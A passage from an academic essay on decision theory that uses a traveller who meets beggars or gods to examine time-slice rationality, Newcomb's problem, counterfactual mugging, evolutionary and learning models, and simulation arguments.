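Some philosophers doubt that earlier attitudes have any authority of their own. Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, argues that your past, including what you believed before, bears on what you ought to believe now only through its effects on your present state of mind. He adds that you should treat your beliefs about your own earlier or later attitudes the same way you treat your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

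One objection to this is that it seems irrational to keep changing one's mind. Hedden describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics at every meal without learning anything new. Hedden agrees that Frank is irrational, but because the same evidence supports the same beliefs, not because Frank ought to agree with himself. Two different people with that evidence should agree as well.

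One of Hedden's arguments concerns personal identity. Suppose a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and creates exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. Hedden argues that we can work out what the Los Angeles copy should believe from the evidence she has, without settling that question. He also thinks that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental states.

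Hedden's paper is about belief, but these arguments can be extended to the traveller. Suppose the traveller resolves to give and then goes through the machine, and each copy meets a beggar. If a resolution binds only the person who made it, the copies must settle whether they are that person before they know whether to give. It seems more sensible for each to decide based on what they now know and want. The plan made at dawn would then have no more authority than advice from a stranger who did not know that a beggar was coming.

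Doody, in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, calls a requirement irreducibly diachronic if someone can violate it without violating any requirement on how they should be at a single time. "Carry out your plans" would be such a requirement for a traveller who sensibly resolves at dawn to give the penny and sensibly prefers at noon to keep it.

Objections from Hedden's critics give this requirement little support. Podgorski, in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, defends norms that govern mental processes. Hedden responded that there could be norms for processes such as reasoning, as long as they derived from more basic norms about single moments. But the traveller might reason flawlessly from dawn to noon and still conclude that it is better to refuse. Snedegar argues in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) that rational people must at least fill in the details of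 their partial plans, but the plan to give a beggar a penny has no details missing.

Hedden's view creates difficulties for resolute choice and for Schmied's loyalty to an earlier self, but it is compatible with some of the other rules that tell the traveller to give. Meacham has a second version of cohesive decision theory that depends only on the person's current beliefs, current values and available acts. It scores a strategy CS by

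Σ cr(ic) × [Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w)],

where the outer sum runs over the starting beliefs ic that the person might have had, and the inner sum over the possible worlds w. The term cr(ic) is how likely they now think it is that their starting beliefs were ic, and u(w) is how much they now value w. Travellers who now remember thinking that gods were as common as beggars will give the penny, and nothing outside their present state of mind enters the calculation.

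This satisfies the first part of Hedden's view. On the reading Meacham prefers, it can also satisfy the second part, which gives a person's own past beliefs no special role. Starting beliefs, on that reading, need not be anyone's past beliefs, so the traveller can give without deferring to an earlier self. The dispute is then whether to evaluate a policy by starting beliefs or by everything one now knows.

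### Branches that can no longer happen

Economists have also debated whether possibilities that have been ruled out can affect what it is rational to do. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Peter Hammond (1988) argued that a choice should depend only on the consequences still available. He showed that if people follow this principle and carry out their plans, their preferences must satisfy the independence axiom, a central assumption of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, a possible result that two gambles share with the same probability should not affect which gamble one prefers.

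Many people violate the axiom in an example adapted from the economist Maurice Allais. There is an 89% chance that you get nothing. Otherwise, you choose between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. In advance, the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many people prefer the second. But if they reach the choice, they may prefer the certain million. Hammond's principle implies that such preferences are defective.

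In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty*, Mark Machina (1989) defended people whose attitudes to risk violate expected utility theory. He thought they should take account of risks they have already run. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and would rather toss a coin than choose between them. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin argues that his mother should toss again, because she still prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. She can reasonably reply that he has had his chance.

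McClennen also rejected the idea that people must ignore what has been ruled out. A resolute person can take the gamble for $5 million because they planned to. He argued that such people do better than those who foresee that they will abandon a plan and have to pay to stop themselves.

In these examples, the disagreement is about attitudes to risk. People who maximise expected utility do not face the same conflict. In the Allais example, they get nothing in the 89% branch whatever they choose, so counting that branch adds the same amount to both options and does not change which one they prefer.

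The traveller maximises expected utility but still faces a conflict, because the result in the god's branch depends on what the traveller does in the beggar's. Under Hammond's principle, the traveller should ignore the god's branch and keep the penny, which means abandoning the plan. In Hammond's decision trees, the results in one branch do not depend on choices in another, so a maximiser of expected utility can follow the principle without abandoning a plan. His theorem therefore does not show that the traveller should follow the principle in this case.

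Machina's argument doesn't help someone who wants to give either. Benjamin's lost chance matters because his mother cares about fairness, and the toss makes it fair for Abigail to have the treat. The traveller cares only about pennies, and having had a chance of meeting a god does not make losing a penny any better. Of the two critics of Hammond's principle, only McClennen offers a reason to give, and it applies only if the traveller actually made a plan.

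### Paying not to look

A variation on the story makes the cost of refusing easier to see. Suppose the traveller can wear a blindfold and hold out a penny to whoever comes. A beggar will take the penny, while a god will leave it, treat the outstretched hand as proof that the traveller would give a beggar a penny, and give the traveller the 1,000-penny coin.

Blindfolded travellers don't know who is in front of them, so holding out the penny is worth an average of 499.5 pennies, the same as the policy of giving. Because the gesture causes the god to pay, even a causal decision theorist will make it. Without the blindfold, a traveller who refuses beggars on sight gets nothing from a god who can predict this. At dawn, such a traveller should therefore be willing to pay up to 499.5 pennies for the blindfold. If it cost 400, they would still make an average of 99.5. A traveller who gives on sight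 would average the full 499.5 without buying a blindfold.

The refuser also has a reason to keep the blindfold on. Suppose someone has stopped in front of them and they can look for free, but if they look, a god would judge them by what they would do if they saw a beggar. Looking would save them a penny if a beggar is there, which is worth half a penny on average, but lose them 1,000 pennies if a god is there, which is worth 500 on average. They should therefore pay up to 499.5 pennies to avoid looking.

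I. J. Good (1967) proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* that someone who maximises expected utility normally has no reason to pay to avoid free information. People who look can always do what they would have done without looking, so the information cannot make them worse off on average. But the proof assumes that looking changes only what they know, and for a refuser on the road it also changes what a god will pay.

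The example therefore counts against the claim that someone who refuses on sight will always welcome free information. It also shows that a refuser may need a device to get what a giver gets without one. But it does not show that refusing is inconsistent, since many sensible people avoid information because of how others will react. For example, someone who would have to tell a life insurer the result of a genetic test might put off the test until after buying the insurance.

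A defender of giving can point out that the two cases differ. The insurer reacts to what the test reveals about the customer's health, which the customer cannot change by resolving to ignore the result. The god reacts to what the traveller would do on seeing a beggar. Travellers who would hold out the penny anyway have nothing to fear from looking, so the refuser is paying for protection against their own later choice, and at dawn that is a real cost of being a refuser. But if the blindfold slips and the traveller sees a beggar, pulling back the hand still saves a penny.

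## Whether givers do better, and what that would show

Over many days, a traveller who gives to beggars will end up with far more money than one who refuses. This may seem to show that the giver is more rational. Philosophers have argued about this kind of evidence since the 1970s, because in Newcomb's problem people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand.

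### The argument from riches

Lewis, himself a two-boxer, reports in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that one-boxers like to taunt two-boxers with the question "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" A giver with a purse full of gold could ask a refuser the same question.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already defended the two-boxers, arguing that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis added that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it wasn't there to take by the time they chose. A refuser can similarly say that there was no decision to make on days when a god came, and no gold to be had on days when a beggar came.

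Lewis, who called the dispute a standoff, did not expect this to persuade a one-boxer, and he gave a proof to explain why. Suppose a predictor promises a million to anyone who makes the choice that evidential decision theory calls irrational. If that choice is taking one box, then taking one box becomes excellent evidence of a million, so the theory recommends it. The same is true of taking both boxes. Such a predictor is therefore impossible, and evidential theorists never have to admit that people they call irrational can expect to get rich.

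There is no standoff in the beggar case, because von Korff's god is close to the predictor that Lewis ruled out. Once a beggar has appeared, evidential decision theory recommends keeping the penny, and the god rewards people who would give it away. This is possible because the act and the reward belong to different branches, so giving is never evidence that the reward is coming. Evidential theorists who refuse beggars are therefore as poor as causal theorists who refuse them, and they need Gibbard and Harper's reply just as much. The same is true when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Meacham explains that Gibbard and Harper used that case to show that evidential theorists can end up poor too.

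The reply is not very strong. Meacham points out that it shows only that causal decision theorists are consistent, which nobody doubted. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, goes further and says that Newcomb's predictor rewards people for a predicted choice of one box, whatever their reasoning, and so does not reward irrationality. Two-boxers can still think that choice irrational, but Greene thinks they should then accept that rational people end up worse off.

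Gibbard and Harper's reply, that the predictor rewards irrationality, can explain why a theory that gives bad answers elsewhere does well in one odd case. But as *Functional Decision Theory* points out, a two-boxer who relies on this reply alone against a rival theory assumes the point in dispute, that one-boxing is irrational. A refuser who says that the god rewards irrationality likewise assumes that giving is irrational.

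The dialogue *Newcomb University* makes fun of the two-boxers' position. An expert on avoiding electric shocks shows a visitor some special outlets. The experts put their fingers in them and get shocked, while children, animals and first-year students leave them alone. The expert explains that those who stay away are mostly irrational. A similar scene about the road would be harder to write, because a refuser who meets a beggar suffers no injury that a giver avoids.

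Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, observes that the older dispute over Newcomb's problem has produced no consensus in 57 years, and argues that taking both boxes is the rational choice in any version that could be staged with present technology.

### Which travellers to compare

Whether givers are richer depends on which travellers one counts. With the usual figures, the average results for a day are as follows:

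| Travellers compared | Givers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the road | Gain 499.5 pennies | 0 |
| Those who met a beggar | Lose 1 penny | 0 |
| Those who met a god | Gain 1,000 pennies | 0 |

A traveller who sees a beggar belongs to the middle row, where the refusers are richer and could ask the givers why they aren't rich.

*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019) examines what makes such a comparison fair through a conversation between two game-show contestants. The transparent box contains $10,000, the opaque box contains a million or nothing, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Erica takes one box and points out that people who do this average $900,000, while people who take both average $110,000. Chloe, who took both, reminds her of Fred. In an earlier round, the predictor had put $100 in Fred's transparent first cup because it expected him to leave the $10 in his second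 cup, and he did leave it. Erica and Chloe had found their own first cups empty. Fred came away richer than either of them, but surely he should have taken the $10.

Erica agrees about Fred, but says his case doesn't count against her because he faced a different choice. Two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, the same evidence and the same relevant probabilities. Chloe thinks a fair comparison must also equalise their opportunities. Two-boxers find the million there only 10% of the time. Someone who took one box in those circumstances would average $100,000, which is $10,000 less than Chloe averages.

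If we are judging what the traveller does at noon, both standards favour refusing. Travellers who see a beggar have the same evidence, so Erica would compare them only with each other. They also have the same opportunities, since none of them can get a coin that day. A giver who points to the gold therefore cannot rely on the standard that one-boxers use in Newcomb's problem. But if we are judging what the traveller resolves at dawn, before meeting anyone, both standards favour giving.

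Comparing only people who have received the same news can be a mistake. Meacham describes a case of Frank Arntzenius's in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether they will win it. Red Sox bettors make $1 more than Yankees bettors among people told they will win, and lose $1 less among people told they will lose. Yet over ten games, people who always bet on the Red Sox lose $7 on average, while people who always bet on the Yankees make $7. The comparisons within each group leave out the fact that betting on the Red Sox usually puts people in the losing group.

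Nothing like this happens on the road, where givers and refusers meet beggars equally often. The refusers' advantage of a penny therefore does not come from their policy affecting who meets a beggar. But for the same reason, it is also fair to compare everyone on the road.

Greene proposes to settle such disputes much as one would test a drug, by varying one thing, holding fixed whatever it does not influence, and recording the average result. If the experimenter varies the act in Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box stay fixed, and taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If the experimenter instead varies the decision theory that people adopt before the prediction, people whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get the million. On Greene's view, the disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers is about whether to vary the act or the theory.

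Greene prefers to vary the theory. False beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can all prevent people from getting what they want, but it seems odd to count their rationality as another obstacle. Judged this way, the best theory recommends taking one box and also smoking in the smoking lesion case, as von Korff wanted.

In the traveller's case, such an experiment would begin when the traveller could first adopt a theory. If the god judged the traveller before birth, there is no suitable starting point, and Greene would say that the experiment tests whatever produced the traveller instead of the traveller's own rationality. If the god judges later, we can take a large group at dawn, assign half of them a theory that recommends giving and the other half a theory that recommends refusing, and send them out. The givers will average 499.5 pennies more than the refusers.

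The experimenter still has to decide whom the travellers will meet. A traveller's theory does not influence who comes down the road, so both halves of the group should face the same conditions. We could send each half the same mixture of gods and beggars, or send everyone a beggar, since that is what the traveller at noon has met. The givers do better with the mixture, but the refusers do better by a penny if only beggars come, though we vary the theory in both cases. Greene's example with transparent boxes avoids this difficulty, because adopting a theory that recommends one-boxing makes the chooser more likely to see the million.

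Greene's point about bad luck doesn't settle the matter either. One can remove the effect of luck by averaging over everyone or by comparing people who had the same luck, and on the road these methods give opposite answers. The argument from riches therefore supports giving only if there is an independent reason to count the travellers who met gods.

### If the gods were the only source of food

Von Korff said that if people could get food only in this way, they would see that the generous were doing well, and generosity would spread quickly.

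A small model of natural selection shows how quickly. Suppose each traveller has one meeting in a lifetime, with even odds of a god, and leaves descendants in proportion to a fitness score. Everyone starts with 10. Giving to a beggar costs 1, and a god's gift is worth 4. Children inherit their parent's policy. A refuser always has a fitness of 10, and a giver has an average fitness of

10 + 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 11.5.

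The ratio of givers to refusers therefore grows by a factor of 1.15 each generation. If givers start as 1% of the population, the ratio begins at 1 to 99, and after n generations it is 1.15ⁿ/99. Givers become the majority after about 33 generations.

| Generation | Givers as a share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 40% |
| 33 | 50% |
| 40 | 73% |
| 50 | 92% |

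A starting fitness of 10 means that people get most of their living elsewhere. Lowering it to 1 comes closer to von Korff's supposition. A giver who meets a beggar then has a fitness of 0 and leaves no descendants. Givers still average 2.5, compared with 1 for refusers, and make up about half of the population after only five generations.

The outcome depends on how common gods are. With these losses and gains, givers die out if gods make up less than a fifth of all meetings. The outcome also depends on whether each person's luck is independent of everyone else's. Suppose instead that everyone in a generation meets a beggar or everyone meets a god. With a starting fitness of 10, the ratio of givers to refusers is then multiplied by 0.9 in beggar generations and by 1.4 in god generations. Giving still spreads, but it typically takes about 40 generations for givers to reach half the population.

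With larger stakes, shared luck can reverse the result. If giving costs 6 and a god's gift is worth 8, givers have the higher average fitness, 11 against 10. But the ratio of givers to refusers is now multiplied by 0.4 in each bad generation and by 1.8 in each good one. One bad and one good generation together multiply it by 0.72, so givers eventually disappear. Selection can therefore eliminate a policy with the higher expected value for each individual.

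*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* uses evolutionary selection to argue for functional decision theory. Its computer simulation pairs members of a large population, typically 10,000 agents, to play games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Each player receives an imperfect signal about the other, and players who earn more are more likely to be copied into the next generation. The paper presents such simulations as a way to answer people who see no sense in reducing the chance of a bad situation once they are already in it. If agents willing to pay spread through the population, their willingness is plainly an advantage.

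Having the disposition to give is an advantage, but this does not show that each act it produces is advantageous. In the first model above, a giver who meets a beggar has a fitness of 9 in every generation, while a refuser who meets one has 10. Giving spreads because other givers, who met gods, have a fitness of 14.

Those other givers are real people, whereas the counterpart who meets a god in von Korff's story is only someone the traveller might have been. Someone who cares about a whole family or population has good reason to hope that its members are givers. If a mother has two children, one who meets a beggar and one who meets a god, the family gains 3 if both are givers. But the child who meets the beggar cannot add to the family's gains by giving. The god's gift to the other child depends on what that child would have done with a beggar, so it will arrive whether or not this one hands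 over the penny.

Von Korff imagined people noticing that the generous did well, which suggests imitation more than inheritance. An imitator who looks at the whole population will see that givers are better fed and copy them, but one who looks only at people who have met beggars will see that the refusers have more.

### A traveller who learns from rewards

A single traveller who learns from experience can develop the opposite habit, refusing. Suppose the traveller keeps a running average of what giving to a beggar brings that day and another of what refusing brings, and increasingly does whichever has the higher average. Giving always loses a penny, and refusing always brings nothing. The gold comes only on days with no choice to make, so it never enters either average.

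The traveller therefore learns to refuse, and becomes poorer as a result. If gods pay in proportion to how often the traveller gives, a traveller who gives to half of all beggars makes an average of 249.75 pennies a day. This falls to about 50 pennies for a traveller who gives to one beggar in ten, and about 5 for one who gives to one in a hundred. A traveller who always refuses gets nothing from the gods.

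In a 2021 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Bell and colleagues proved a general result about such learners. They studied what they call Newcomblike decision processes, in which rewards and later situations can depend on the learner's policy as well as on the act. In one of their examples, a self-driving car drives carefully on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which days, so careful driving looks good. But if the car always drives carefully and people know it, they may cut in front of it more often.

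Their central idea is a ratifiable policy. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every act it might select has the highest expected reward, given that one is following it. Write π(a | s) for the probability that policy π selects act a in situation s, and q(a | s, π) for the expected reward of doing a in s while otherwise following π. Then a must maximise q(a | s, π) whenever π(a | s) is above zero.

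A learner who keeps trying every act can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy. On the road, refusing is the only such policy, although giving has the highest average reward.

This result need not hold for a learner that stops trying one of the acts. The policy it settles on then needs only to be weakly ratifiable, meaning that the acts it selects are equally good. Any policy that always selects the same act meets this condition. A traveller whose parents taught them that refusing is terrible, and who never refuses, could go on giving and collecting gold.

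Since then, researchers have studied a similar problem called performative reinforcement learning, where deploying a policy changes its environment. A policy is performatively stable if it would be the best choice in the environment it brings about, were that environment fixed. It is performatively optimal if it does best when its effects on the environment are counted. On the road, refusing is stable, because if no god ever pays, refusing saves a penny. Giving is not stable, because refusing would still save a penny if every god were certain to pay, but it is optimal, by 499.5 pennies a day.

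Until recently, methods in this field aimed for stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gave the first method that provably reaches an optimal policy in reasonable computing time. The method tries slightly different policies, measures how well each does as a whole, and moves in the direction of improvement. The guarantee requires that the environment respond smoothly and that the objective include a large enough bonus for acting randomly. If the god pays in proportion to how often the traveller gives, the basic idea works easily on the road, because giving to an extra 1% of beggars always raises average income by about 5 pennies a day.

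*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies what learning needs to reach a stable policy, without limiting how sharply rewards may respond to the policy. A traveller's policy changes only the rewards, not who turns up, but even if a method always found a stable policy, the one it found on the road would be to refuse.

Aryal and colleagues' learning program carries forward the value of branches that did not happen and chooses what does best in the worst case. It found the best policy in Newcomb's problem. But it handles only problems with a single situation, and the traveller's problem has more than one, because the traveller decides after seeing who has come.

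A traveller could learn to give without advanced methods, by following one policy for a month and the other for the next, then comparing the totals. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners assign values directly to policies and come to choose the one with the highest expected utility. The monthly learner and the daily learner can have the same experiences and draw opposite conclusions, because only the monthly learner counts days with gods. The monthly totals are a better guide to choosing a policy at dawn, but they are no evidence that giving to a beggar ever left the traveller richer that day than refusing would have.

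### When paying wins whichever way the coin falls

In the examples so far, the givers' gains come on other days, in other branches or to other people. Chris Leong and a writer known as Cousin_it independently devised a puzzle in which givers gain in the same branch where they pay. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a coin, tells you how it landed, and asks you for $100 either way. It then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

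| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | Gain $9,900 | Gain $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | Lose $100 | Gain $10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | Gain $10,000 | Lose $100 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 |

If the coin lands heads, paying leaves you $100 poorer than not paying, whatever you would have done after tails. The same is true after tails, so the person who sees heads and the counterpart who sees tails are like the two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Yet someone who always pays ends up $9,900 ahead of someone who never pays, however the coin lands.

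This makes it a much better case for the argument from riches. Payers are richer than non-payers among all players, among those who saw heads, and among those who saw tails, so someone who never pays cannot blame the difference on bad luck or an unfair comparison group.

Leong thought the puzzle shows that we should evaluate policies instead of separate acts. People who refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging often say that once they know how the coin landed, they should ignore what would have happened had it landed the other way. If they apply this principle in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, they will refuse to pay and forgo $9,900 whichever way the coin lands. So the principle must be wrong, and Leong thought that rejecting it removes the strongest objection to paying in counterfactual mugging.

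A reader replied that the payer in the new puzzle also collects. You are the same person whether you see heads or tails, and that difference gives you no reason to act differently, so you can expect your two decisions to match. You can therefore pay in order to get $10,000 yourself, much as a one-boxer takes one box, without caring what happens to a counterpart. In counterfactual mugging, however, someone who pays after tails gets nothing back.

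Leong accepted that paying in the new puzzle does not commit anyone to paying in the old one. He suggested making the two cases less alike by having Omega ask for $100 after heads and $200 after tails. Then you can't assume that your decisions will match, and may have to compare whole policies. But the reader's reasoning still works with a fairly weak connection between the decisions. It favors paying after heads if doing so raises the probability that you would have paid after tails by more than one percentage point. It favors paying after tails if doing so raises the probability that you would have paid after heads by more than two percentage points. If you always pay, you still gain $9,900 after heads or $9,800 after tails.

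One version of the puzzle shows how much being willing to give can benefit the giver. Suppose that each day chance sends the traveller either a blind beggar or a lame one, and no god appears during the day. In the evening, a god brings 1,000 pennies to any traveller who would have given a penny to the other beggar. People who give to both kinds of beggar make 999 pennies every day, and people who refuse both make nothing. A traveller who meets the blind beggar would be foolish to disregard what they would have done with the lame one, because that evening's 1,000 pennies depend on it.

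A traveller can agree with all of this and still refuse von Korff's beggar. They can accept that what they would have done in another branch matters when it affects what they receive in this one, but deny that what they would have received in another branch matters.

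## Reasons to give that survive meeting the beggar

A traveller who sees a beggar can answer most arguments for giving by pointing out that the plan dates from dawn, when they knew less. Two other arguments start from the traveller's position at noon. The first is that the traveller should care about the counterpart who meets a god. The second is that travellers who see a beggar cannot be sure they are on the road, because they may exist only inside a god's prediction.

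### Giving for the counterpart's sake

The first argument is that giving the penny is a kindness to someone very like oneself. Easwaran's remark that the traveller gives up a penny so that a counterpart can have gold suggests this argument if read literally. But if a beggar has come, no god has, and nobody receives gold. Saying that the counterpart receives gold only means that the traveller would have received it if a god had come.

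It is hard to see who benefits from that. A benefit normally makes someone's life better than it would otherwise have been, and the only life a penny improves here is the beggar's. The traveller in the story values only pennies, and a fact about what would have happened does not add any. Other people do sometimes value such facts, as when a runner who trips near the finish may be glad to know that she would have won.

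David Lewis's view that all possible worlds are as real as ours gives the traveller no reason to pay, even though it makes the counterpart's gold real. On that view, worlds where a giver meets a god and worlds where a refuser meets a god exist whatever anyone does, so handing over a penny adds nothing to the gold they contain.

Suppose the traveller still cares about the counterpart, and values each of the counterpart's pennies at a fraction w of one of their own. With a reliable god, giving is then worth wR − c at noon, so with the usual figures the traveller gives if w exceeds 0.001. But this concern agrees with the plan made at dawn for every price and prize only if w equals p/(1 − p), which means caring less about counterparts whose branches were less likely. If gods came on only one day in 10,000, a traveller who valued the counterpart's pennies as much as their own would still give,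 even though the policy of giving would lose about 0.9 pennies a day on average. If the concern has to follow the odds this closely, it does little more than restore the probabilities the traveller held at dawn.

Caring about the counterpart is also not enough to make a causal decision theorist give. The penny doesn't cause a god in another branch to pay, so a causal theorist who loved the counterpart would still regard the counterpart's fortune as settled and keep the penny. A selfish traveller would keep the penny under either theory, but an evidential theorist who cared about the counterpart would give, because giving is evidence that the counterpart does well.

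### If every branch is real

According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, when a quantum event could turn out in several ways, all of them happen, in separate branches of reality whose weights match the usual probabilities. If such an event decides who comes down the road, then the counterpart is a real person with the traveller's name and memories, who is looking at a god at noon. The branch weights also provide the ratio p/(1 − p) that ordinary concern lacked.

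The gold is now real, but it belongs to someone else. At dawn there was one traveller who could look forward to both futures, but by noon there are two people who share a past, and neither will spend the other's money. A selfish traveller might feel about the other as one feels about a twin, or feel nothing.

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov blocked this defence by stipulating a coin that lands the same way in almost every world. The effect of this is easy to calculate. If the coin lands heads in a share h of worlds, a policy of paying brings your real counterparts a weighted total of

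h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100,

which is positive only if h is above 1/101, or about 1%. In Nesov's version h is far smaller, so someone who pays for the sake of real counterparts should refuse. The $4,950 comes entirely from your not having known how the coin would land.

A comment beneath the post extends this to a case where Omega won't toss the coin for another thousand years but asks for $100 today because it already foresees tails. The calculation before the toss is the same, since it requires only that the odds were even as far as you knew. Another reader replied that this holds only if Omega's choice to offer the bet did not depend on its knowledge of the result.

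The road may well be like Nesov's coin. If today's beggar set out last night, nearly every branch that begins at dawn contains the beggar, even though the traveller at dawn thought the odds were even. There would then be hardly any counterparts with gold for the traveller to care about, so many worlds would leave the puzzle as hard as before.

### Charity and the veil of ignorance

Others have compared paying in these puzzles to giving to the poor. A 2018 blog post, *"Counterfactual mugging" a.k.a. "charity"*, quotes a passage by Scott Alexander in which God asks for $5 after heads and would have given $1,000,000 after tails to anyone willing to pay. Alexander imagines a poor person approaching a rich one. The poor person explains that God decided which of them would be rich, and that before the decision the poor person had resolved to be charitable, if rich, to anyone who would have done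 the same. Alexander thought that people who would pay God might also give here, and that this leads most of the way to Rawls's veil of ignorance, the temporary ignorance behind Rawls's hypothetical contract.

The arithmetic is the same if chance makes one of two people rich and the other poor, and a gift lowers the rich person's well-being by 1 unit and raises the poor person's by 10. Before the draw, a rule that the rich person gives is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 units to each of them. After the draw, the rich person only loses by following it.

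But the poor person exists, so a rich person who rejects the idea of an imaginary agreement can still see someone in need and help. On the road, the person who gains from the policy never appears, and the penny goes to the beggar, whose hunger we are supposed to ignore in the story. Anyone who gives because of the comparison has probably found a reason to help the beggar, and would have that reason even if there were no gods.

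Alexander's rich person also has to consider what the poor person would have done. A character in the comic story *Being John Rawls* turns this into a theory of charity, under which we should give only to poor people who would have given to us if our positions had been reversed. The traveller doesn't have to consider this, because the god's payment doesn't depend on whether the beggar is a miser. Alexander also mentions two difficulties his readers would have to overlook: whether the poor person can really predict your thoughts, and whether they made their resolution before they knew they were poor. Von Korff's story settles the first by making the predictor a god.

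All these forms of concern give up the assumption that the traveller is selfish, which makes the puzzle easier in the same way that kindness to beggars does. A comment on *SUDT*, a post about a simplified updateless theory, describes a problem with trying to keep the assumption by counting every counterpart as oneself. If someone copies an updateless agent, both copies will care equally about the first copy, whereas two copies of an ordinary selfish person would each want the money for themselves. The commenter concluded that updateless choice is incompatible with selfishness, and was no longer sure that it gives the right answer to counterfactual mugging.

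### A traveller who might be a simulation

The second argument, which does not need a counterpart in another branch, is that the traveller may be a simulation. Suppose the god predicts people by simulating them. The god runs a copy of the traveller's mind, shows it a beggar and sees what it does. If the copy is good enough, it has the traveller's memories and believes it is on the road. Several readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* pointed out that someone whom Omega asks for money therefore cannot tell whether they are the real chooser or Omega's simulation.

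Suppose the god runs one simulation on each day it comes, and none on other days. Then every day contains exactly one experience of seeing a beggar. A real traveller has it with probability 1 − p, and a simulated one with probability p. Someone who sees a beggar therefore learns nothing about which kind of day it is, and should assign probability p to being the simulation.

If they are real, giving costs c. If they are the simulation, the penny is imaginary, but giving leads the god to pay the real traveller R. Provided that the simulation cares about the real traveller's purse as if it were its own, giving is worth

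pR − (1 − p)c,

which is exactly the ex ante value, or 499.5 pennies with the usual figures. This calculation takes the traveller's experience fully into account and appeals to no earlier plan. It is also causal, because the simulated act produces the payment. A causal decision theorist who accepts it will give.

The earlier noon calculation assumed that a traveller who sees a beggar can be certain a beggar is there. The simulation argument drops this assumption, and so comes close to bringing back gods disguised as beggars. A simulated traveller sees a beggar on a day when a god has come, even though the case stipulates that travellers can tell the two apart. Nesov's version has a similar difficulty, because his Omega is perfectly honest, yet a simulated chooser hears that the coin landed tails when it landed heads. If Omega never lied even to its simulations, hearing "tails" would prove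 that you were real.

### A god who simulates every traveller

The match with the ex ante value depends on when the god runs the simulation. Suppose the god simulates the traveller every morning, before chance decides who will come. There is still one sighting of a beggar on a day when the god comes, but there are now two on a day when a beggar comes, one simulated and one real. The simulated traveller's choice has no effect on a day when a beggar comes.

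Someone who sees a beggar faces a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget the first waking. Halfers think she should give heads a probability of 1/2 whenever she wakes, and thirders think she should give it 1/3. On the road, a thirder weights each kind of day by its number of sightings, so a beggar day, which has two, gets twice its original weight. A halfer keeps the original probability of each kind of day and divides it equally among that day's sightings.

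Causal and evidential theorists also differ here. A causal theorist considers only what this one act brings about. An evidential theorist who expects all the copies to act alike considers what happens if they all give. With a penny at stake against 1,000, the four combinations give these results:

| Theory and rule | Value of giving | Chance of a god at which giving breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, thirding | [pR − (1 − p)c]/(2 − p) | 1 in 1,001 |
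| Causal, halfing | pR − (1 − p)c/2 | 1 in 2,001 |
| Evidential, thirding | [pR − 2(1 − p)c]/(2 − p) | 1 in 501 |
| Evidential, halfing | pR − (1 − p)c | 1 in 1,001 |

Only the first and last agree with the plan made at dawn. If gods come on one day in 1,500, the policy of giving loses a third of a penny a day on average. A causal halfer will still give, expecting to gain about a sixth of a penny, because they put the chance of being the real payer at half what it was at dawn.

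The causal halfer can also err in the other direction. Suppose the god runs 1,000 simulations on god days only and obeys one of them at random, so each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the payment. With even odds, a halfer's chance of being a simulation is still one half, so giving is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, and with more simulations the halfer will refuse. A thirder counts all the simulations, which exactly offsets the smaller influence of each.

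### Beliefs that make causal decision theory agree with the plan

Cooper and colleagues asked whether this approach works in general, that is, whether a causal decision theorist facing any problem of this kind can have reasonable beliefs about who and where they are that lead them to endorse the policy that is best ex ante. They judge what is best ex ante by evidential standards, so their question also covers a god who read the traveller's character before birth.

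In Newcomb's problem, if a chooser thinks they are equally likely to be real or the predictor's simulation, one-boxing is worth $499,500 more than two-boxing. A predictor can be right 75% of the time by tossing a coin, then deciding at random whether to fill the box after heads and consulting a simulation after tails. The chooser's chance of being the simulation is then a quarter for a halfer and a third for a thirder, and a causal decision theorist takes one box either way. A god could use the same method on the road. Half of all god days would then contain a simulation, and a thirder's verdict would depend on whether 0.5pR is greater than (1 − p)c, which is also the dawn condition for a god who is right 75% of the time.

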